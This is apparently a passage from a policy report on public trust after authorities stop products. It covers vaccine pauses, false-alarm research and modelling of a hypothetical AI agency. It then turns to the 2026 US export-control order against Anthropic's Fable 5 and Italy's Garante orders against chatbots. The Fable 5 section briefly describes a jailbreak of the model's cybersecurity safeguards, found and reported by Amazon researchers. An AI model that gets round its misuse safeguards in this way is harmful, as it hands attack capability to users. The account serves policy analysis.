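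There is some evidence that reassurance helped. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey shortly before the EMA's statement of 18 March with those who answered shortly after. It estimated that the statement, together with the return of the vaccine in most countries within hours, raised willingness to get vaccinated by almost 50 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because other studies put the preceding fall at 4 to 11 points. The main estimate relied on about 130 people, and its margin of error ran from 21 to 83 points. The study supports the view that reassurance worked, but it does not reliably measure the size of the effect.

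In *Stemming the tide of distrust* (2022), Plunk, Sheehan and colleagues found resentment in Virginia that seems to have gone deeper. They interviewed and surveyed residents of low-income housing from late April 2021 and held group discussions until January 2022. Residents named the Johnson & Johnson pause as an important source of distrust, and one 65-year-old Black woman said, "We feel betrayed." Another resident explained that people in her community did not distinguish between health officials, the police and social services. The pause had strongly influenced 8% of the 111 survey participants, or only about nine people. They had much less faith in COVID-19 vaccines in general, even after allowing for their trust in institutions, but they may already have distrusted the vaccines before the pause, since the study had no earlier measurement.

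On balance, the pauses did lasting harm to the reputation of particular vaccines but probably only briefly reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated at all. The effect on trust in the authorities was small on average, but it could have been serious for a minority, and the large European surveys ended too soon to rule that out. None of these studies measured whether people thought health authorities should keep the power to pause a vaccine, so they can't show how the pauses affected the authorities' legitimacy.

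### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for an AI regulator is that many people greatly overestimated the number of clots reported before the Johnson & Johnson pause. The CDC's web page on the pause mentioned "a small number of reports". When Mishra and Dexter asked people to guess the number, which was six, 69% of one group and 47% of the other said 100 or more. If an AI agency cited "a small number of incidents", people would also have to guess the number, and might well guess too high.

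Petersen and his colleagues cite an experiment in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but helped preserve trust in the health authorities. That trade-off seems good for an oversight body, though less so for the company whose product it has stopped. In *The decision to put vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca*, the Danish Health Authority (2021) described the illnesses that had prompted its suspension of the vaccine, reported that the EMA had analysed 25 cases of these and similar side effects, and said how much longer the suspension would last.

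An AI agency would often struggle to do the same. Vaccine safety officials can compare the rate of illness among vaccinated people with the rate in the general population. An AI agency may judge a model dangerous because of something it did in a test, with no victims to count. Publishing the details might also help people misuse the model. The agency would then have to issue something close to the unexplained order in the example, or ask a trusted outsider to vouch for evidence that the public can't see.

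Vaccine pauses also followed an established routine. Officials could describe them as normal precautions, and most lasted only a week or two. People could usually wait or take a different vaccine. AI has no comparable routine that the public would recognise, and fixing a dangerous model could take far longer than reviewing a few dozen medical cases. Jain and Lorgelly warned against applying their result even to future vaccine pauses if the risks, the length of the pause or the public's view of the regulator were different, and an AI stop order would differ in all three.

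People with low trust might even react differently. An AI agency often has no part in approving or promoting the model it stops, so someone who distrusts the agency has no particular reason to distrust the model. They may dismiss the warning and resent losing a useful tool. The example predicts this reaction, which could damage the agency more than the vaccine pauses damaged health authorities. If AI agencies came to license models before release, they would be in a position closer to that of health authorities, and a stop order might make distrustful people more afraid of AI in general.

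A rough calculation illustrates how much the starting level of trust could matter. Suppose the 67% of Americans who lack confidence in their government to regulate AI reacted to a stop order like the people who distrusted the CDC, and the rest reacted like those who trusted it. About 28% of the public would then trust the safety system more and 39% would trust it less, compared with 34% and about 26% for the vaccine pause. This is not a forecast, because confidence in AI regulation differs from trust in the CDC, and people who think the government is too passive might welcome the order.

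## What repeated interventions do to trust

When an oversight body regularly stops AI systems, the public judges each new order partly by the earlier ones. If earlier orders seem to have been false alarms, people may lose trust and ignore a later order that is justified, which researchers call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. But repeated interventions may also become routine, or persuade people that someone is keeping watch.

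No one has tracked public trust across a long series of AI interventions, not even in Italy, where the data protection authority has issued several orders against AI systems. The evidence therefore comes from weather warnings, nuclear safety and food recalls. The hypothetical AI agency introduced earlier is still useful for working out how repeated orders would affect trust if people reasoned consistently.

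### How trust adds up over several orders

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply repeatedly in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% belief that the agency is careful corresponds to odds of 1. Each new event multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(event | careful) ÷ P(event | careless)

As before, 10% of models are dangerous. A careful agency stops 12.5% of all models and a careless one stops 40%, so each unexplained stop multiplies the odds that the agency is careful by 0.125 ÷ 0.4, or 0.31. A careful agency clears 87.5% of models and a careless one clears 60%, so each clearance multiplies those odds by 0.875 ÷ 0.6, or 1.46. About three clearances therefore offset one unexplained stop.

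| The agency's record so far | Belief that it is careful |
|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 50% |
| One unexplained stop | 24% |
| Two unexplained stops | 9% |
| Three unexplained stops | 3% |
| One unexplained stop and three clearances | 49% |
| One unexplained stop and seven clearances | 81% |

A careful agency typically stops one model in eight and clears the other seven. People would come to trust it more if they noticed the clearances, but they probably wouldn't, because stop orders make news and clearances change nothing for users. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing the result of every review, including approvals.

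Repeated interventions also widen disagreement between people who started with different suspicions. Among people who suspect the agency of doing too little, two unexplained stops would raise belief that it is careful from 50% to 98%, based on the earlier figures for a careless agency that rarely acts. Among people who suspect it of stopping too much, the same two stops would lower that belief to 9%.

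Repeated orders might also change what people believe about AI, which the calculation leaves out. If people came to think that more than about 47% of the models under review were dangerous, an unexplained stop would no longer reduce their trust in the agency, because a careful agency would then stop more models than a careless one.

### The base-rate problem

The rarer dangerous models are, the larger the share of stops that hit harmless ones. Suppose a careful agency stops 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 models are dangerous, it stops 80 dangerous models and 495 harmless ones, so 86% of its stops hit harmless models. If 10% were dangerous, the share would be 36%.

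False alarms would make up 99% of a careless agency's orders, compared with 86% of a careful agency's. The public would need to see many cases to tell the two agencies apart, because there is an almost even chance that a careful agency's first five orders would all be false alarms.

More accurate tests would help, but for half of its stops to be correct, the agency could stop no more than about 0.8% of harmless models, instead of 5%. An easier solution is to screen models first and fully test only the suspicious ones. If 30% of those were dangerous, only 13% of the careful agency's stops would be of harmless models, provided its main tests worked as well on this group.

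An agency may also be right to accept many false alarms. Suppose leaving a dangerous model in use does twenty times as much harm as withdrawing a harmless one. To minimise total harm, the agency should then withdraw any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. Among models just above that threshold, roughly 19 withdrawals out of 20 will be false alarms, so people who judge the agency by its error count would think it incompetent.

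American weather forecasters have had similar figures for years. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings in the United States over one five-year period were false alarms.

### Why prevented harm looks like a false alarm

Stopping a dangerous AI model looks the same afterwards as stopping a harmless one, because neither goes on to cause harm. A tornado warning is easier to check, since it doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down. People can tell whether a stopped model was dangerous only if it had already done harm, if it stays in use in another country, or if someone reproduces the fault in a test.

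This makes a good record look worse than it is. If 10% of models are dangerous, 64% of the careful agency's stops are correct. But if people treat the absence of harm after each stop as proof that the model was harmless, each stop multiplies the odds that the agency is careful by 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 0.125, instead of 0.31. Two stops then reduce belief that the agency is careful from 50% to less than 2%, when 9% would be justified.

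A missed hazard has a date, victims and usually an investigation. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 good and bad statements about the management of a nuclear power plant. The bad statements lowered trust more than the good ones raised it, as Eiser and White recount in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). Slovic's explanation was that bad news usually concerns a distinct incident, whereas good news is vague. Few people, for example, think of a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant as an event.

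Eiser and White then asked whether people react equally badly to every kind of error. They described eight events at a nuclear plant and asked participants how each would change their trust in its managers. The managers had either correctly recognised a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well. Each of these four outcomes had an open version, in which the managers told the public, and a closed version, in which they did not. In the open false alarm, for example, the managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty.

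A false alarm that managers disclosed raised trust more than a correct detection they disclosed, and a false alarm they concealed did not lower it. Only a concealed failure to detect a danger lowered trust heavily. Trust fell much less when managers admitted that they had ignored signs of corrosion before a toxic leak. On a scale plotted from −3 to +3, events that managers disclosed changed trust by an average of +0.22, and events they concealed changed it by −0.80. Whether managers had judged the danger correctly made no significant difference. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) reports the same pattern from two experiments.

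In the invented example, a proven false alarm does more damage than a missed hazard only because the example assumes that people fear an agency that intervenes too often. For people who fear an agency that rarely acts, a proven false alarm would raise belief from 50% to 83%, and a missed hazard would lower it to 18%. The participants seem to have judged the nuclear managers as people with this second fear would. When people judge this way, one missed hazard can reduce trust more than several false alarms, an imbalance also familiar to drug regulators. In a later experiment by the same researchers, a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe also reduced trust in doctors in general.

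These results overstate the approval that a body issuing stop orders could expect. The events were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing from a shutdown. The managers were halting their own plant, which is closer to a developer pausing its own system than to a public authority ordering a shutdown. Each participant judged single events, so nobody knows whether they would view a tenth false alarm as favourably as the first.

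### Crying wolf in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested in an experiment how repeated false alarms affect decisions. They analysed the decisions of 354 students, who each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 simulated nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the risk of freezing was above 20%.

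Most of the students also received advice from a computer aid. The researchers varied the risk at which it recommended salting, which changed how often it gave a false alarm. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the detailed results. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that their decisions matched the aid's advice no more often than the decisions of students without the aid would have by chance.

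| Risk at which the aid advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was lower where false alarms were more frequent, though LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But compliance was low at the highest false-alarm rate and even lower at the lowest. LeClerc suggests that the low compliance at the lowest rate occurred because a warning aid that rarely gives false alarms also misses many real freezes. An AI agency that acted only on near-certain evidence to protect its reputation would run the same risk.

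Telling people how likely a freeze was increased compliance more than slightly reducing false alarms did. Among students whose decision aid advised salting at a 20% risk, those who also saw the probability of freezing had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who did not. Their trust was higher too, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, though chance could explain that difference. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on compliance or trust.

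The experiment compared only high false-alarm rates, so it can't show how much trust a body would gain by cutting them from, for example, 60% to 10%. It also averaged trust over the whole game. Two earlier results in LeClerc's dissertation provide more evidence about the order of events. In one experiment, almost 60% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms, and participants followed its advice for an average of only three trials before abandoning it. In another, people who began with inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust when the forecasts improved. In the Bayesian calculation, three clearances offset one stop regardless of order, but real people may give early failures much more weight.

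### Tornado warnings

The strongest sign that false alarms matter outside the laboratory comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for other influences on casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

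They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. The National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, therefore could not save lives simply by issuing more of them and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer to reduce false alarms.

Casualty records can't show whether residents of areas with many false alarms ignored warnings or differed in some other way that the researchers could not measure. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study what people thought of the warnings. Respondents who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. A comparison with the service's archives showed that perceptions of accuracy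 partly reflected the real local record.

Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and asked what they had actually done. People in counties with higher official false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of acting by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

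People hardly noticed the false alarms that seemed to affect them. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. The official false alarm ratio did not predict people's answers once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the answers did not predict whether people had acted.

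Two limitations weaken the evidence for the link with behaviour. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. The official ratio had at most one value per event, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged caution.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. In four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, neither the official false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates were unrelated to the official ratio. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

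| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Trust and response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust and a weaker response when people thought warnings inaccurate |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Recent behaviour | Less action where the ratio was higher |
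| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Recent behaviour | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Protective action, by residents' own account | No link |

The results differ partly because official false alarm ratios have little to do with how many false alarms people perceive. If people barely know the official ratio, their answers to a question about accuracy also reflect how much they like the weather service. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms. So in the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, low trust may have caused some of the complaints about accuracy rather than resulted from them.

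The studies also measure different outcomes. It is easy to tell an interviewer that you would shelter, and people may give the answer they think responsible. A death count depends on the few people directly in a tornado's path, so it can reveal a change in behaviour too small for a survey to detect, but it can also reflect poor housing or a bad road. Frequent false alarms probably make some people less careful, but the effect is too small or too uneven to appear in every study. Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect, and LeClerc cites evidence that most people who evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane would evacuate again.

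In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described it as a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of forecasters lying. If an AI agency explains why its evidence justified an order, people are more likely to see the order as reasonable even if it turns out to be mistaken.

### Food recalls

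Food regulators intervene far more often than an AI agency is likely to. Canada issues more than a hundred food recalls a year, and in 2012 beef from one company led to 90 recalls in 26 days. Some researchers worry about recall fatigue, in which consumers get so many notices that they stop paying attention.

Charlebois, Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *A Review of Food Recalls in Canada*, surveyed 1,049 adults in March 2018 and concluded that such fatigue was present, but their figures only weakly support this. When shown three real recalls and an invented one, fewer than 4% of respondents correctly identified which were real. When asked how many recalls there had been in 2017, 83% guessed too low. This shows that people remember recalls poorly, but not that repetition made them indifferent. The researchers surveyed volunteers from a market research panel only once, so they could not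 observe change over time. 57% of respondents also said recalls had become more of a concern to them over the previous five years, which is hard to reconcile with growing apathy.

About 71% of respondents agreed that hearing about food recalls made them confident because it meant the regulatory system was working. But 47% agreed that recalls worried them because the system was failing to keep contaminants out, so at least 18% or so must have agreed with both statements. They may have trusted the regulator to find contaminated food but doubted that it could prevent contamination. A series of AI stop orders could produce the same mixed feelings.

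### What decides between erosion, habit and confidence

Trust is most likely to erode when every intervention burdens people and they never learn whether it was necessary. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where evacuation sirens repeatedly went off without cause. One resident said she no longer trusted the alarm and would wait to find out whether it was real. Each time it sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. This is only an anecdote, and if nobody came the first time either, false alarms can't fully explain why people stayed away.

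The weather studies may understate this danger for AI. People who doubt a tornado warning can ignore it, but a stop order takes the model away from everyone. Those who have lost faith in the agency would have to try to get around the order or ask politicians to abolish the power to issue it, and none of these studies measured demand for abolition. The laboratory results suggest that the first few orders could matter most, so a new agency would be wise to begin with cases it can explain in public.

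People are more likely to get used to repeated interventions when each one is narrow. A food recall takes one product off the shelf, and most shoppers can buy another. Weather forecasters also reduced the burden of their warnings by narrowing them. Until 2007 they warned whole counties. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under those warnings, and warnings drawn around the storm itself would cover an estimated 70% to 75% less area. An AI agency could likewise restrict one feature or one age group's access before it withdraws a whole model.

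Getting used to tornado warnings is dangerous because they protect only the people who respond to them. An order to stop an AI system, however, works even if the public pays no attention. Public indifference might therefore suit an AI agency quite well, at least until a company or government tried to weaken the agency and it needed people to defend it.

Confidence can grow if people already fear inaction more than interference and the agency is open about its mistakes. An AI agency might also gain more trust by publishing the standard it applies to every model than by publicising each dangerous model it catches. In another study that Eiser and White describe, news of a good safety policy at a nuclear plant raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, while news of a single good event raised it by 0.83 and news of a single bad event lowered it by 1.55.

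## Government orders against AI systems

Three authorities have issued the best-known stop orders against AI systems. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Italy's data protection authority has acted against a series of AI products since 2022. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company Cruise's driverless cars in October 2023. Without surveys of trust in these bodies from before and after the orders, the best evidence of their legitimacy is how critics, courts, lawmakers and users responded.

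### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, offered to the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The safeguards were very important because, according to Anthropic, the model found and exploited such weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts.

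Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

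The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

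Later accounts often treat the ninety minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export-control order, as the law firm Spencer Fane does in its commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline was given by phone and expired nearly three hours before the letter existed. Anthropic evidently let the deadline pass. The letter then took effect immediately, and the company took less than five hours to comply.

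Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The letter's terms allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but in practice it led Anthropic to take the models down completely, as the government had already demanded by phone.

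### An export law applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notify a single company that it needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model on national security grounds.

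Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But his order covered foreigners from every country. An AFP report in Japan Today noted that no government had ever banned an advanced AI model made by one of its own companies.

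In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person in the world.

A bigger legal doubt is whether using a chatbot counts as exporting it. The user gets answers but never receives the model. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the agency lacked that power.

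The government's best reply would be that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. This is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because export rules exclude the machine-readable form of a program from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The order was doubtful at the first of Beetham's levels of legitimacy, which is whether the body followed its rules.

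### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration before release, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

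Officials also said that Anthropic had left them no choice. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the government had issued the order reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as an isolated case. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's response.

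Distrust had been building before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by The Washington Post that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

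In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. No other departments had formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

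### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the threat and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified officials of the planned release several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

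Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

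These tests are good evidence that the demonstration revealed no special danger. They are weaker evidence about what else the same method could have drawn out of Fable 5, which is presumably what worried officials. Anthropic responded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. The government never published its evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office that Kessler credited with assessing such risks rated Fable 5's safeguards more highly than the order implied, although Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI reached this view before or after the order.

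### The private settlement

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

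According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Lutnick's final letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. BIS often explains its restrictions in the government's official journal, but the two sides negotiated this agreement in private, and it gives the next company little guidance.

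Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which included giving the government early access to powerful models and providing computing power for official testing. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. The classifier stopped the method more than 99% of the time, but it blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

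The settlement left the public unable to tell whether the order was a false alarm. The government could say it had forced Anthropic to repair a weakness, and Anthropic could say it had only blocked routine security work that other models would do anyway. To most people, the Fable 5 order therefore still resembled the unexplained order in the earlier invented example, which lowered trust among those who feared interference and raised it among those who feared neglect.

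### Who objected, and to what

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized how the government acted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for regulation, told AFP that officials should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of "political favoritism". The AI researcher Gary Marcus also wants the government to examine powerful models before release, but in *The White House's shambolic AI policy* he called the order hasty and arbitrary because users can jailbreak essentially every model of this kind.

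Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute objected that companies out of political favour might suddenly have to pull products from the world market late on a Friday. Ten days before the order, the president had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Thierer as saying the vetting was now "not voluntary at all". Kessler partly confirmed this in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS could limit their models if they stayed outside the scheme.

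In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, criticised policy made through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether lawmakers should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. In October, after the order had ended, Londono (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits.

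Few of these critics denied that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said that it should, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The dispute was about the order's legal basis, evidence and speed, and several groups responded by proposing a proper statutory procedure. Among experts, the order seems to have reduced approval of the government's conduct more than acceptance of its power to stop a model. Committed opponents of licensing are an exception.

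Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen defended the order, although both had opposed AI regulation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely attacked milder rules under President Biden.

People readily suspected favouritism because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks had accused the company of using fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by ordering all federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. Anthropic sued the government.

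There is some evidence against a political motive. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Mayer Brown also reports that another developer, at the government's request, initially released its next models only to a small group of trusted partners. The cases differ, though, because that developer had shown officials its models in advance and Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

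Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order. Anthropic had described its own models as exceptionally dangerous and repeatedly called for export controls, so Marcus concluded that it had brought the trouble on itself "to a considerable degree". Two days before the order, Amodei had urged policymakers to start the slow process of making policy. A company that publicly warns about its products gives an oversight body a justification for acting against them, but a general warning about powerful AI doesn't show that a particular model is unsafe.

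No published poll about the order itself has come to light. Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 American adults from 13 to 15 June, starting the day after the order, and found that 68% said the government needs to regulate AI and 13% said it does not. The question did not mention Fable 5.

### Italy's data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, is the closest example of a single body that has repeatedly stopped AI systems. Parliament elects its four board members for seven years. The Garante enforces the European Union's data protection law, which lets it ban a company from processing personal data. It can therefore stop a chatbot over how the company handles data, but it has no general power to judge whether AI is dangerous.

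In 2022 the Garante fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and banned it from collecting or processing any more data on people in Italy. The Garante's first order against a chatbot, in February 2023, concerned Replika, which offers users a virtual friend or partner. The Garante objected that its American developer, Luka, did not check users' ages and that the chatbot could harm children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

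The ChatGPT order followed on 30 March 2023. The Garante's president signed it alone, under an urgency rule that requires the board to confirm such decisions later. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models and did not keep children out.

OpenAI blocked Italian users, and in April the Garante published a list of conditions for ChatGPT's return. The service came back on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check that relied on self-reported ages. Anyone could compare these changes with the published conditions, a comparison that was impossible with the Fable 5 settlement.

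The order against ChatGPT by Italy's regulator, the Garante, was controversial in the country. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called it disproportionate, and many users tried to get around it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that Italian output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Interest in tools for evading internet blocks also rose. These findings show that people wanted ChatGPT, but they don't show that people denied the regulator's right to ban it. Other European regulators did not disown the Garante, and within two weeks they had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

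In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the earlier violations and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. By then the temporary ban had long since ended and OpenAI had long since changed its service.

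The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and banned them from processing Italians' data on 30 January. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores. In October 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people, whose operator was based in the British Virgin Islands. Such orders are hard to enforce against companies without offices or assets in Italy, and easily evaded orders may make the authority look weak.

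### Did the AI orders damage the authority?

The Garante's most serious troubles started in late 2025 and had other causes. It had fined the public broadcaster RAI €150,000 because the investigative programme *Report* aired a private conversation between a former minister and his wife. In November *Report* accused the board of being too close to politicians and companies. It revealed that a board member had visited the headquarters of the governing party, Brothers of Italy, shortly before the decision on the fine. He denied that the visit was connected to the decision. The programme also alleged that the Garante had let a possible fine on Meta over its camera glasses lapse.

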